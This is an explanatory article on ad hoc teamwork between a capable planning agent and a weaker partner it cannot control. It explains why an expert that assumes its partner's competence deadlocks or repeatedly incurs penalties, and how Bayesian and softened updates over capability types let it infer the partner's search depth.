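# Ad hoc teamwork between a strong agent and a weaker partner it cannot control

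## What is the problem of working with a weaker partner you cannot control?

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation towards a shared goal between agents that have not trained together, have not agreed on a plan and do not control one another. An agent here is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers study how to design one such agent to be useful to whatever partners it meets. Some partners will be less capable than the agent, and a strong agent that ignores the difference can make the team perform worse than two weak agents would.

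*Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small grid game. A red and a blue avatar share a board with a narrow tunnel, where one has to give way to the other. The team earns 30 points when the red avatar collects a red coin and 1 point when the blue avatar collects a blue coin. A coin that the wrong avatar collects disappears and earns nothing. Two programs, one for each avatar, play for 20 turns in all. The more capable program, the expert, plans 30 moves ahead, and the less capable one, the novice, plans 10.

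Two experts score 90, because the blue avatar waits while the red one goes for the valuable coins. Two novices cannot plan far enough to reach the red coins, so they send the blue avatar through and score 4. When an expert moves the red avatar and a novice the blue one, the avatars meet in the middle of the tunnel, neither gives way, and the team scores 0. (All scores are medians of five runs.)

The mixed team fails because its expert plans as though the novice could also look 30 moves ahead, and so expects it to step back. An expert that never revises this assumption is called an oblivious expert. Jin and colleagues also tested a capability-aware expert, which estimates its partner's ability from the partner's moves. It gave way after one turn of deadlock, and the team scored 4, which is better than 0 but only matches the score of two novices. The team still cannot reach 90 points, because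 that requires a stronger partner and the expert cannot replace the one it has.

### Definition and origin

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, traces ad hoc teamwork to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to 2010. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that works well with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them are "individually capable of contributing". They give the example of strangers without a common language who rush to help an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has a phone or knows first aid. A person with first-aid training should treat the victim, unless one of the others turns out to be a doctor. The problem therefore included judging others' abilities relative to one's own from the start.

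Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions that characterise the problem:

- **No prior coordination.** The agent has had no chance to agree roles or signals with its teammates, or to train with them.
- **No control over teammates.** The agent cannot change how its teammates choose their actions. It may influence what they do, but only through the ways in which they already respond to events.
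- **A common objective.** Teammates may have further aims of their own, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

In ad hoc teamwork, the strong agent cannot control its partner, whereas in multi-agent reinforcement learning a designer trains several agents together by trial and error. According to Mirsky and colleagues, teams trained this way often perform well together but poorly with unfamiliar partners.

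Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester draws a team from a pool, checks that its expected score reaches a set minimum, removes one member at random and puts each candidate in the vacant place in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The minimum applies to the team, so the definition allows a weak agent in the pool as long as some team that includes it performs adequately. The 2010 paper discusses weak partners, for instance in an informal soccer match where a strong player moves to the centre of the field because the others are worse.

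### The vocabulary of planning

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the positions of both avatars and the remaining coins. An *action* is a move available in that state, and the *reward* is the number of points that the move brings. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every state. The *value* of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

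Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most programs cannot follow this calculation to the end of a long task, so they stop after a fixed number of moves, called the *planning horizon* or *search depth*. The novice in the tunnel looks for the highest joint reward over the next ten moves and ignores anything after that.

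The partner affects the expert's calculation through the transition function P, because the next state depends on both agents' actions. The expert therefore needs a model of its partner's policy before it can compute any values, and an error in that model affects the whole plan. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Friends on the Fly* that there is no limit to how wrong a plan can be when it is based on an imperfect model of one's teammates.

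### The best joint plan and the best response

The *best joint plan* is the combination of policies that would earn the most if one designer could choose for both agents. The *best response* is the policy that earns the most given what the partner will actually do. The two can differ, as in a three-by-three payoff matrix from *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009). The table shows the four corners of that matrix, and each entry is the payoff that both agents receive.

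| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert plays a0** | 25 | 0 |
| **Expert plays a2** | 0 | 40 |

The best joint plan is a2 with b2, which earns the team 40. But if the partner always plays b0, the expert's best response is a0, which earns 25. If the expert keeps playing a2 instead, the team earns 0 every round.

Usually the expert is unsure what its partner will do. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning II* define the best response for this case as the action with the highest expected value, where the expert weights each outcome by the probability its model gives to the partner's action. Suppose the partner plays b2 with probability p and b0 otherwise. Then a2 is worth 40p on average and a0 is worth 25(1 − p), so a2 is better only when p exceeds 25/65, or about 0.38. The oblivious expert in effect sets p to 1. In the tunnel the rewards are more unequal (90 if the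 blue avatar waits, 4 if the red one does, 0 if neither does), so it is reasonable to try for the better plan at first, but not to keep trying after the partner has shown that it will not move.

### Four reasons why a partner may not do its part

A partner that keeps choosing b0 doesn't explain why. There are at least four possible reasons, and the right reply depends on which is true.

A weaker partner may be unable to take the best action. Stone and colleagues describe a game, first analysed by Stone and Kraus, in which a "teacher" can pull any of three levers and a "learner" can pull only the two with the lower average payoffs. No demonstration will get the learner to pull the best lever, so the teacher has to know which actions its partner can take and divide the work accordingly. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes inferring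 a partner's abilities from the record of an earlier joint task. The method simulates that task under different assumptions about the partner's abilities, compares the results with what happened, and uses the estimate to plan the next task with the same partner.

A partner may also be able to carry out an action but not plan far enough ahead to find it worthwhile. The novice in the tunnel, for example, can wait, but waiting brings no reward within ten moves. Wall of Fire, a second task from Jin and colleagues, has the same effect because it puts a strip of penalty tiles between the novice and the coins. In such cases, the expert needs to estimate the partner's search depth to predict its moves. It can then settle for a plan that the partner will support, or steer towards states from which the reward is within the partner's search depth.

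The partner may also lack information. The learner in the lever game does not know the levers' payoffs and always chooses the one with the best average so far. If the teacher pulls a lever with a lower payoff than its own best one, the learner sees the result and may choose better afterwards, so later gains can make up for the teacher's short-term loss. Teaching makes sense for this partner, but not for one that only lacks ability. The learner has both limits, since information can improve its choice between its two levers but can never let it pull the third. A partner may also lack information about the expert. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein suggest that the partner in the payoff matrix above may stay with b0 because it doubts that the other agent will play its part of the better plan.

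Finally, the partner may have different goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies this case in a grid with four corner tiles, which give a reward only if both agents occupy the same one. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and the agents can value the same corner differently. A centre tile gives 0.2 to an agent that reaches it alone. An agent cannot move after stepping onto any of these five tiles, so one that goes to a corner its partner does not value also loses the 0.2. A goal is worth pursuing only if it rewards the agent and the agent can either reach it alone or shares it with a teammate. If the two share no goal, the agent should work alone, and a better estimate of its partner's ability would not change that. This case is at the edge of ad hoc teamwork as Mirsky and colleagues define it, because their definition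 presumes a common objective. Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that the vast majority of existing work goes further and gives every teammate the same reward function.

An expert that mistakes its partner's inability for ignorance will give up reward to teach lessons the partner cannot use. If it mistakes the partner's short search depth for a different goal, it may abandon a partner that would have helped once the coins were closer.

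### Libraries of partner types

Much of the earlier research focused on predicting a partner's behaviour directly, without considering the reasons for it. In this approach, the designer prepares a library of *types*, each a model of how some kind of partner chooses its actions. During the task, the agent keeps a *belief*, a set of weights over the types, and revises it as it observes the partner.

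PLASTIC, the algorithm that Barrett and colleagues introduced, is a well-developed example. In its model-based version it works as follows:

1. Before the task, the agent receives hand-written models of possible teammates or learns models from teammates it has observed. Each model gives the probability of every action in every state.
2. At the start of the task, the agent gives each model the same weight.
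3. After each observed action, the agent computes a loss for every model, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that action. It multiplies the model's weight by (1 − η × loss), where η is at most 0.5, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. To choose its own action, the agent simulates many possible continuations. For each one it draws a model from its current belief and lets that model play the teammates.

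The update in step 3 is deliberately milder than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Suppose two models have equal weight, and one gave the observed action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1. Bayes' rule would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, while the step 3 update with η at 0.5 changes them to about 0.63 and 0.37. The milder update matters when no model in the library is quite right, because Bayes' rule can eliminate a generally good model after one action that the model had ruled out.

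Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in a pursuit game, in which four predators have to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The teammates were programs that 29 students had written for a course, without designing them for ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC had only four hand-written models of teammates, none of which was based on these programs. On a 20-by-20 grid, the team with PLASTIC caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 times when the fourth predator copied its teammates. Imitating teammates is thus a poor substitute for a best response to them, and a rough model of them can be good enough. Barrett and colleagues call the agent optimal only in the sense that, with correct models and enough planning time, it does the best it can with these teammates, which may be well short of what a better team would do.

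Most researchers assumed that teammates were competent, although a library can include weak ones. This was partly because of how the problem was defined. Mirsky and colleagues state that teammates are assumed to have skills useful for the task. Test procedures also favored competent teammates. For another set of teammates, Barrett and colleagues kept the best 12 programs from a class of 41 students. Those 12 could all catch the prey in under 15 steps on average on a small grid. The set of 29 was filtered much less, losing only one program that never caught the prey and one that took too long to compute. Taylor-Davies and colleagues observe that where researchers did vary the teammates, they mostly varied their "style" and kept them otherwise alike, with a few exceptions such as teams of robots with different bodies.

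Jin and colleagues believe they were the first to study ad hoc teamwork between agents with different computational capabilities. The lever game had already featured a less capable partner in 2010, but Jin and colleagues added an unknown limit on how well the partner can plan. Their method still assumes that the possible levels of ability are known in advance and form an ordered list. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which considers an AI manager for mixed teams of people and programs, raises the same reservation about capability-aware models and lists adapting to teammates' individual capabilities as an open problem.

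### What the stronger agent can compute

An expert that can search 30 moves ahead can stop at 10 to see which move a 10-move planner would choose, but a novice limited to 10 moves can't simulate the expert. Jin and colleagues formalize this with an ordered list of capability types, in which an agent can evaluate the policy of any type at or below its own but none above it. When a novice has to predict a stronger partner, it substitutes the strongest type it can compute, which is its own. The expert can simulate that substitution too, so it can predict the novice's mistakes about the expert. The stronger agent therefore has to do most of the adapting.

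In these experiments the expert can simulate the novice reliably because the two differ only in search depth. They have the same actions, rewards and search method, and both know the whole board. If a weaker partner reasons in some other way, the expert's predictions of it will be less exact. The expert can also predict a partner that lacks information, provided it knows how the partner learns. In the lever game, the teacher knows the learner's rule and has seen every result the learner has seen, so it can work out which lever the learner will pull next, or that the learner will pick at random among untried levers. A deeper search does not reveal what another agent wants, however, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues supply that knowledge from outside, as a noisy signal of each teammate's goals.

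## Why does a good planner keep walking into harm beside a novice?

The expert can predict a novice by stopping its own search early. An oblivious expert never does this, and the Wall of Fire task of Jin and colleagues shows how that can harm the team. Two players take turns to move a single avatar up, down, left or right. The avatar starts on neutral ground, and a band of fire tiles separates it from the coins. The team loses 2 points for each move that ends on fire and gains 100 points for each coin, once per coin. An episode lasts 20 turns, ten for each player. The novice looks 2 moves ahead, and the expert looks 20 moves ahead.

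| Team | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two novices | 0 | The avatar stays on neutral ground |
| Two experts | 1490 | Five steps through fire (−10), then fifteen coins (+1500) |
| Oblivious expert and novice | −20 | Ten steps into the fire, each followed by a step out |
| Capability-aware expert and novice | −2 | One step into the fire, then neutral ground |

(Scores are medians of five runs.)

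The mixed team scores 1510 points less than two experts, but only 20 of those points are lost through the expert's choices. The novice makes every second move and uses it to leave the fire, so the expert cannot get the avatar to the coins whatever it does. The most any expert can earn with this novice is therefore 0.

### What each player calculates

Suppose the expert has just moved the avatar onto the first fire tile. If the novice steps back, it loses no points over its next two moves. If it goes forward, it loses 4, because both moves end on fire. The novice steps back, which is the best choice as far ahead as it can see. It has the same reward function as the expert and would collect coins if it got near them. If the five fire tiles lie in a straight row, a novice on the fourth would see one more fire tile and then a coin, worth 98 points together, and would go forward.

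The expert sees the coins from the start. Its search builds a tree of possible move sequences, estimates the rewards along each branch and passes the totals back to the current position. On the partner's turns, the oblivious expert assumes the partner will pick the move the expert itself rates highest. Entering the fire therefore appears to be worth 1490 points and staying out 0. But the novice has to make half the moves in this plan, and the plan fails at the novice's first move.

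As in the tunnel, the first attempt is still a reasonable gamble. If the expert gives up after one failure, the expected value of entering is 1490p − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the partner is also a 20-move planner. This is positive whenever p is above 2/1492, or about 1 in 750. The capability-aware expert also enters once and loses 2 points, so the oblivious expert goes wrong only when it enters a second time.

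*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why assuming that the other player is competent is sensible in competitive games but risky in cooperative ones. The score a program plans for on that assumption is the least it can get against an opponent, but the most it can get with a partner. In the paper's competitive example, the program picks the branch that gives it 3 points against best play, and gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it picks the branch that leads to 8 points if both play well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

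### Why the loop does not end

The oblivious expert notices that the avatar has moved back and replans from there, but it doesn't treat the novice's move as evidence about the novice. Since the avatar is back where it was and the expert's model of its partner hasn't changed, the expert makes the same plan again.

Carroll and colleagues built a planner of this kind for a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The planner works out the best joint plan, carries out the first action, observes its partner's action and then replans. It did very well with a copy of itself. With a program trained to imitate human players, its score dropped far below the score of a planner that knew the imitator's policy. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the drop seemed to come from the planner expecting its partner to move optimally, when the partner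 actually moved much more slowly. Replanning after every move did not correct this expectation.

The oblivious expert in effect starts with a weight of 1 on the partner type "looks 20 moves ahead" and 0 on every other type. Bayes' rule revises a weight by multiplying it, so a weight of 0 stays at 0. The expert therefore could not learn that its partner is a novice even if it applied the rule after every move.

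Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps to one type, that type is on the agent's list and the agent initially gives every type on the list a weight above zero. In their repeated two-player games with ten candidate types, the agent often identified the right one within three to five rounds. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a listed type that is only similar to the true one can be enough.

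Albrecht and colleagues also describe what can happen when the partner's true type is missing from the agent's list. They call a list of types *critical* if it can lead the agent into a permanent cycle in which it believes its actions will complete the task, although only different actions would. In their example, the agent must choose the same action as its partner to complete the task. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The only type on the agent's list also alternates, but starts with right. The agent therefore chooses the opposite of its partner's action in every round and never completes the task.

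A wrong list does not always have this effect. Albrecht and colleagues give the agent two other types, one that always chooses "right" and one that repeats "left, right, right". Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent completes the task by then. To guard against critical lists, Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. As this model improves, the agent's belief shifts towards it and the cycle ends.

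The expert in the Wall of Fire keeps entering the fire even as the episode nears its end. Reaching a coin takes six moves, so an expert that moved first and counted the remaining turns would stop entering after eight attempts and lose 16 points. The reported loss of 20 requires ten attempts. This fits Jin and colleagues' definition of their players, who maximise the reward over the next 20 moves regardless of how many turns are left.

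### How large the loss can become

In an episode of T turns with a penalty of c points for each step into the fire, the oblivious expert and the novice lose cT/2 points. If c is 2, that is 200 points over 200 turns and 2,000 over 2,000 turns. Nobody collects the coins, so the expert always has a reason to enter. The capability-aware expert loses c points only once, however long the episode lasts.

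A higher penalty also increases the loss, until the expert no longer finds the coins worth the crossing. With a penalty of c, its 20-move plan is worth 1500 − 5c, which is positive when c is below 300. At a penalty of 299, the expert would expect to gain 5 points and the team would lose 2,990. The loss can grow further if the coins' value rises with the penalty. Doubling both doubles the loss without changing either player's behaviour. This is what Jin and colleagues mean when they write that differences in capability can lead to "arbitrarily poor outcomes". Discounting later rewards limits the loss from an endless episode, but the limit still rises in proportion to the penalty.

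### Deadlock instead of repeated harm

In the Narrow Tunnel, the game with the red and blue avatars, the same mistake produces a deadlock and a score of 0. Standing still carries no penalty, so the pair loses only the 4 points it could have collected, however long it waits.

The novice in the tunnel also misjudges its partner, waiting for the expert to step back as a 10-move planner would. Each player would predict a copy of itself correctly, so both teams of equals avoid the deadlock.

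Albrecht and colleagues' description of a critical list fits the tunnel better than the Wall of Fire. The expert in the tunnel could help by giving way but never does, whereas nothing it could do in the Wall of Fire would bring the team to the coins.

In both tasks, a novice paired with a capability-aware expert earns only about as much as two novices do: both teams earn 4 points in the tunnel, and in the Wall of Fire the mixed team earns −2 and the two novices earn 0. When the expert is oblivious instead, the mixed team earns 90 points less than two experts in the tunnel and 1510 less in the Wall of Fire. Capability awareness recovers 4 of those points in the tunnel and 18 in the Wall of Fire.

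A similar deadlock occurs between language models. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put pairs of agents on a narrow grid where one has to move away from its own goal to let the other through. All the agents used LLaMA-3.3-70B, but they reasoned about their partners differently. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order-0, predicts the partner's action, and chooses its own to fit. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order-1.

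An order-2 agent overrates an order-0 partner because it expects the partner to take the order-2 agent's moves into account. These pairs almost never finished within the 30-step limit, while pairs of an order-1 and an order-0 agent needed only seven or eight steps on average. The order-1 agent reasons less deeply than the order-2 agent, but its assumption about the partner is correct.

### Expecting too little of a capable partner

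An expert can also make the opposite mistake and take a capable partner for a novice. The table below compares the effects of the two mistakes in the Wall of Fire task. The expert never revises its assumption, and the partner who looks 20 moves ahead is an oblivious expert who moves first. Jin and colleagues measured the scores in the top row, and those in the bottom row follow from the rules of the task.

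| | Partner looks 20 moves ahead | Partner looks 2 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert assumes 20** | 1490 | −20 |
| **Expert assumes 2** | −20 | 0 |

In the bottom left cell, the capable partner steps into the fire. The expert is sure that its partner will turn back at the next opportunity, so it steps out to limit the loss. The pair repeats this ten times, with the capable partner now making the same mistake as the oblivious expert. Underrating the capable partner loses 1510 points compared with the correct assumption, while overrating a novice loses 20. Because these losses are so unequal, the expert should first assume that its partner is capable and revise that assumption if the partner turns back.

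Low expectations can also be harder to correct. If two experts each take the other for a novice, neither enters the fire and the team scores 0. Neither is surprised, because a real novice would also stay out. Albrecht and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two types of partner behave identically as long as the agent keeps choosing one particular action. An agent that does so predicts its partner perfectly but never learns its type. In the Wall of Fire, an expert can escape this situation if it believes there is even a 1% chance that its partner is capable, because entering once is then worth the risk.

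The language-model agents made this mistake too. When Mu and colleagues paired two order-1 agents, each assumed the other was not reasoning about it. On the narrow grid, all such pairs ran out of time, presumably because both kept adjusting to a move the other did not make. On a wider grid, they took an average of about 23 steps, compared with about 6 for pairs whose assumptions fitted their partners. In checkers, Jin and colleagues found that an expert that treated its novice partner as an opponent played too conservatively and did worse than the capability-aware expert.

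### What the toy tasks leave out

Jin and colleagues designed both grid tasks to produce the failure, and small changes would remove it. For example, if the fire tiles lie in a row, as before, a novice that looks exactly five moves ahead sees only fire from neutral ground, so two such novices would stay out and score 0. From the first fire tile, however, the novice sees four more fire tiles and then a coin, worth a total of 92 points, so it would go on. The oblivious expert would be right to enter, although its partner is much weaker than it assumes. The failure also depends on the shared avatar, which lets the novice undo each of the expert's steps.

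Such loops need players who behave regularly. Mu and colleagues tested this in a repeated game in which two agents score only if they choose different options. With two options, mismatched pairs that remembered only the previous round scored 0 out of 75. When the researchers added a third option and made the model's choices more random, the same pairs averaged between 40 and 66 points. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the separate effect of each is unknown. Most of the well-matched pairs did worse after the changes.

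In their cooking game, Carroll and colleagues paired a planner with a partner trained on human play. The planner had a model of this partner, trained on different human games. To keep the computation manageable, they made both programs choose actions without randomness. The two often got stuck in loops for the rest of the episode and earned little or no reward. This planner did not assume a perfect partner, so a model that is only somewhat wrong can also cause a loop if the planner never revises it.

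A partner who learns can end a loop by adapting, which the novices in the grid tasks cannot do. Carroll and colleagues also paired people with agents trained only on copies of themselves. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues present this as an informal observation and suggest that such adaptation may partly explain why agents that ignored human behaviour did less badly with real people than with the simulated partner.

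The two grid tasks show that an oblivious expert can do worse than a novice would in its place. They were designed to show this, so they don't establish how often it happens in other tasks. In checkers, the capability-aware expert outperformed the oblivious one by only a few percentage points.

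## How can the expert work out how far ahead its partner can plan?

The capability-aware expert keeps a weight for each search depth its partner might have and updates them after every move the partner makes. Jin and colleagues don't need a library of behaviour models for this, because the expert can generate each model by stopping its own search early.

### The basic update

In these experiments, a player's capability type is its search depth. A player knows its own type but not its partner's, and it may compute only the moves that its own type or a weaker one would choose. Without this rule, a 10-move planner could play like a 30-move planner by working out what a 30-move planner would do.

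When players observe the game without error, the method works as follows:

1. At the start, the expert gives a weight of 1 to its own type and every weaker type, and a weight of 0 to any stronger type.
2. When the partner is about to move, the expert works out which actions a planner of each type would rate highest.
3. After the partner acts, the expert multiplies each type's weight by the probability that this type would have chosen that action. If a type rates k actions equally highest, each of them has a probability of 1/k. All other actions have a probability of 0.
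4. On its own turn, the expert chooses the action with the highest expected value. Each type's prediction of the partner counts in proportion to that type's weight.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule with equal starting weights. The weights need not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total turns them into probabilities.

### One retreat from the fire

Suppose the expert considers every depth from 1 to 20. The five fire tiles lie in a straight row, and a planner looks exactly as many moves ahead as its depth. The expert moves the avatar onto the first fire tile, which leaves the nearest coin five moves away. A planner with a depth of 4 or less sees only fire ahead and steps back, while one with a depth of 5 or more sees a coin and goes forward. Before the partner moves, the expert therefore predicts that it will go forward at 16 of the 20 depths.

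After the partner steps back, the expert multiplies the weights of depths 5 to 20 by 0 and those of depths 1 to 4 by 1, so each of the four remaining depths has a probability of 1/4.

The expert will never find out which of the four planning depths is right. A 3-move planner and a 4-move planner would act differently on the second fire tile, but the avatar can reach that tile only if the partner moves it there. The expert's decision doesn't depend on the answer, because the partner would retreat again at any of the four depths. Entering again would therefore lose 2 points, while staying out would lose none.

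If the partner has the first turn and stays on neutral ground, the expert learns slightly less. The nearest coin is six moves from there, so the partner could be planning anywhere from 1 to 5 moves ahead. The expert should still try the fire once, because a partner that plans 5 moves ahead would continue from the first tile. The chance of having such a partner is 1 in 5, far above the 1 in 750 at which the attempt breaks even.

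The planners in the experiments have less sharp limits because they use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position partly by playing random moves from it. A planner of depth d builds a tree d moves deep and can then play up to d more moves at random. The novice with a depth of 2 can therefore find rewards up to four moves away, but the nearest coin in this example is five moves away. A planner with a depth of 3 would sometimes reach a coin by chance, so it is harder to say at which depths a planner would go on.

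### Beliefs about beliefs

In the Wall of Fire only the expert adapts. If both players adapt, each also has to consider what the other believes. In the Narrow Tunnel, for example, whether the expert should give way depends on whether the partner expects it to. That expectation depends on the partner's belief about the expert's planning depth, which changes as the partner watches the expert move. So the expert needs a belief about the partner's belief, the partner needs a belief about that belief, and so on without end. Some methods calculate only a fixed number of these levels, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of players and possible beliefs.

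One existing solution for equally capable players is to imagine a *public agent*, an observer that sees only what all the players see. Every player can calculate this observer's belief, so nobody has to guess it. When the players are unequal, the calculation has to be simple enough for the weakest one. If one player can plan 30 moves ahead and the other only 10, the team would have to rely on what the 10-move planner can infer.

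Jin and colleagues replace the single public belief with a *capability type structure*, a set of beliefs, one for each type. A stronger type's belief contains every weaker type's belief. A player obtains a weaker type's belief by setting the weights of all types above that type to zero.

Suppose the possible depths are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expert's depth is 8 and the partner's is 4. The expert's belief about the partner has four weights, and the partner's belief about itself, from an onlooker's point of view, has two, for depths 2 and 4. To work out what a partner of depth 4 would believe, the expert sets its own weights for 6 and 8 to zero. The two remaining weights are the same as the partner's, because both players saw the same moves and made the same calculation. The expert does not know that the partner's depth is 4, but it can do this for every depth it considers possible. Beliefs at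 all higher levels reduce to the same numbers, so the players never have to build the infinite series of beliefs.

This works only if a type's weight never depends on knowledge that the type lacks. When the expert works out what a 4-move planner would do, it must use beliefs that such a planner could hold, even if the expert knows better.

The players don't need to communicate, but they must run the same procedure with the same value estimates. This requirement is hard to meet in ad hoc teamwork, which by definition excludes prior coordination. If the partner does not adapt, the expert needs only an accurate model of how a planner of each depth chooses its moves.

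### What the theorems guarantee

Jin and colleagues prove two results for players who observe the game and estimate values without error. According to the consistency theorem, if the players' beliefs form a capability type structure before an action, they still do after it. The proof follows the example above. Two players start with equal weights for the types they can both simulate, find the same best actions for each type and multiply the weights by the same factors.

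By the correctness theorem, a player assigns the same probabilities as an ideal observer who can compute every type's policy, provided the partner is no stronger than the player. If all of a player's weights fall to zero, the partner must be stronger. A 2-move planner using the method would conclude this as soon as it saw the expert step into the fire, because neither a 1-move nor a 2-move planner would do so. It would still have to predict the expert's moves by planning only 2 moves ahead.

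Neither theorem guarantees that the belief will settle on the partner's true type. Jin and colleagues point out that, depending on the game, even the ideal observer may never identify it. In the Wall of Fire, the four shallow depths keep equal weights however long the episode lasts.

Albrecht and colleagues describe two types of partner that behave identically as long as the agent cooperates. Even if the agent stops cooperating, it cannot be certain which type it has. After each round in which the agent does not cooperate, one type stops cooperating for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If both types were equally likely beforehand and the partner stops after the first such round, their probabilities become 1/6 and 5/6. They stay at those values because both types behave identically from then on.

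An expert can therefore plan well with an uncertain belief if the remaining partner types would all act the same way in the situations ahead. The uncertainty becomes a problem when the task changes. Removing two of the fire tiles, for example, would put a coin three moves from the first tile, and planners with depths of 3 and 4 would go forward. The expert would then estimate a 50% chance that its partner would go forward, and would have reason to try again.

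### Why one odd move breaks the exact update

Multiplying a weight by zero is irreversible. If a 20-move planner steps back from the fire once by mistake, the expert rules out depths 5 to 20 and never enters again, although the pair could have collected the coins.

A novice's mistake can be just as harmful. If a novice that plans 2 moves ahead accidentally goes forward from the first tile, the expert rules out depths 1 to 4. When the avatar next stands on the first tile and the novice steps back, the expert rules out the remaining depths. All the weights are now zero, which by the correctness theorem implies that the partner can plan more than 20 moves ahead.

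This can happen even when neither player blunders. With random simulations, two runs of the same search can rank two nearly equal moves differently, and a robot may sense the board slightly differently from its partner. Jin and colleagues warn that such errors can build up when both players adapt, because a small difference between the players' beliefs leads to unexpected moves, which increase the difference.

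### A more forgiving update

To handle errors, Jin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test in step 3 with a *loss*. For each type, the loss is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the partner took, both as a planner of that type would estimate them. The expert adds up each type's losses over time and calculates the weights from the totals:

weight of type c ∝ exp(−L(c) / T)

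Here L(c) is the accumulated loss of type c, and T is a positive number called the *temperature*. When T is near zero, any loss eliminates a type, much as in the exact update. When T is very high, all types keep nearly equal weights whatever the partner does.

The loss here depends on how much worse the partner's action was than the best action under a given type, whereas the loss in PLASTIC depends on how improbable the action was. If the action's value under a type is only 0.01 below that of the best action, a temperature of 0.1 reduces the type's weight by about 10%, whereas the exact update would eliminate the type.

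For checkers, Jin and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 and a maximum loss of 0.5 per action. An action with the maximum loss therefore multiplies a type's weight by exp(−5), or about 0.007. This reduction is severe but reversible, because an equally large loss for a competing type would bring the two level again.

In the Wall of Fire example, suppose each of the depths from 5 to 20 incurs the maximum loss when the partner retreats. Their combined probability falls from 80% to 2.6%, which is still above the break-even point of 1 in 750 (about 0.13%), so an expert using exactly these numbers would enter the fire a second time. After a second retreat, the probability falls to about 0.02%, and the expert would stay out. The expert in the experiment lost only 2 points, which means it gave up after one retreat. The checkers settings therefore illustrate the softer update but don't reproduce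 the experiment's result.

Jin and colleagues also prove consistency theorems for this update, which require the temperature to rise during the game. If the errors can take any form within a known limit, the temperature after t actions is 6tN, where N is the number of players. If the errors are random and independent, the temperature is √d × t^(2/3), where d is a constant that depends on how much certainty the designer wants. At these temperatures, the theorems limit how far two players' beliefs about the same partner can drift apart, but they do not show that the beliefs are correct.

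These temperatures are so high that the expert would learn very little. With two players, the first schedule gives a temperature of 12t, so a type with the maximum loss of 0.5 on every move would keep 96% of the weight of a type with no loss, however long the game lasted. The second schedule is hardly better for a checkers game, which the experiments stop after 120 moves, about 30 of them by the partner. With four possible types and 95% certainty, the constant d in the proof is about 1,900, and after 30 moves a type with the maximum loss on every move would also keep about 96%.

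The constant temperature of 0.1 lets the expert learn quickly, but it follows neither schedule, so the theorems do not cover it. Any evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

### Searching with an uncertain partner

The expert also has to use its belief when it plans. Jin and colleagues developed *capability-aware Monte Carlo tree search* for this. It differs from the oblivious expert's search at the partner's turns.

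Each position in the tree stores a separate value estimate and visit count for every search depth. Before each pass through the tree, the expert randomly picks a search depth for its partner, weighted by its belief about how deep the partner searches. At the partner's turns, the search uses the values stored for the picked depth, and at the expert's and any opponents' turns it uses the deepest values available. A smaller search, limited to the picked depth, also explores the positions the partner would consider. This smaller search cannot start further searches, so the extra computation grows only in proportion to the expert's depth.

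The search first looks one move ahead, then two, and so on up to the expert's limit. If the expert records the results after each level, a single search shows what planners of every shallower depth would do. The expert runs this search before each of its partner's moves and calculates the losses after seeing the move. It compares how often the search visited each action, because these planners choose the action they have visited most.

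Deeper planners also use more computation, so the list of types ranks players by computing effort as well as by how far ahead they plan. In checkers, a planner with a depth of 8 makes 7,200 passes through the tree before each move, and one with a depth of 2 makes 600.

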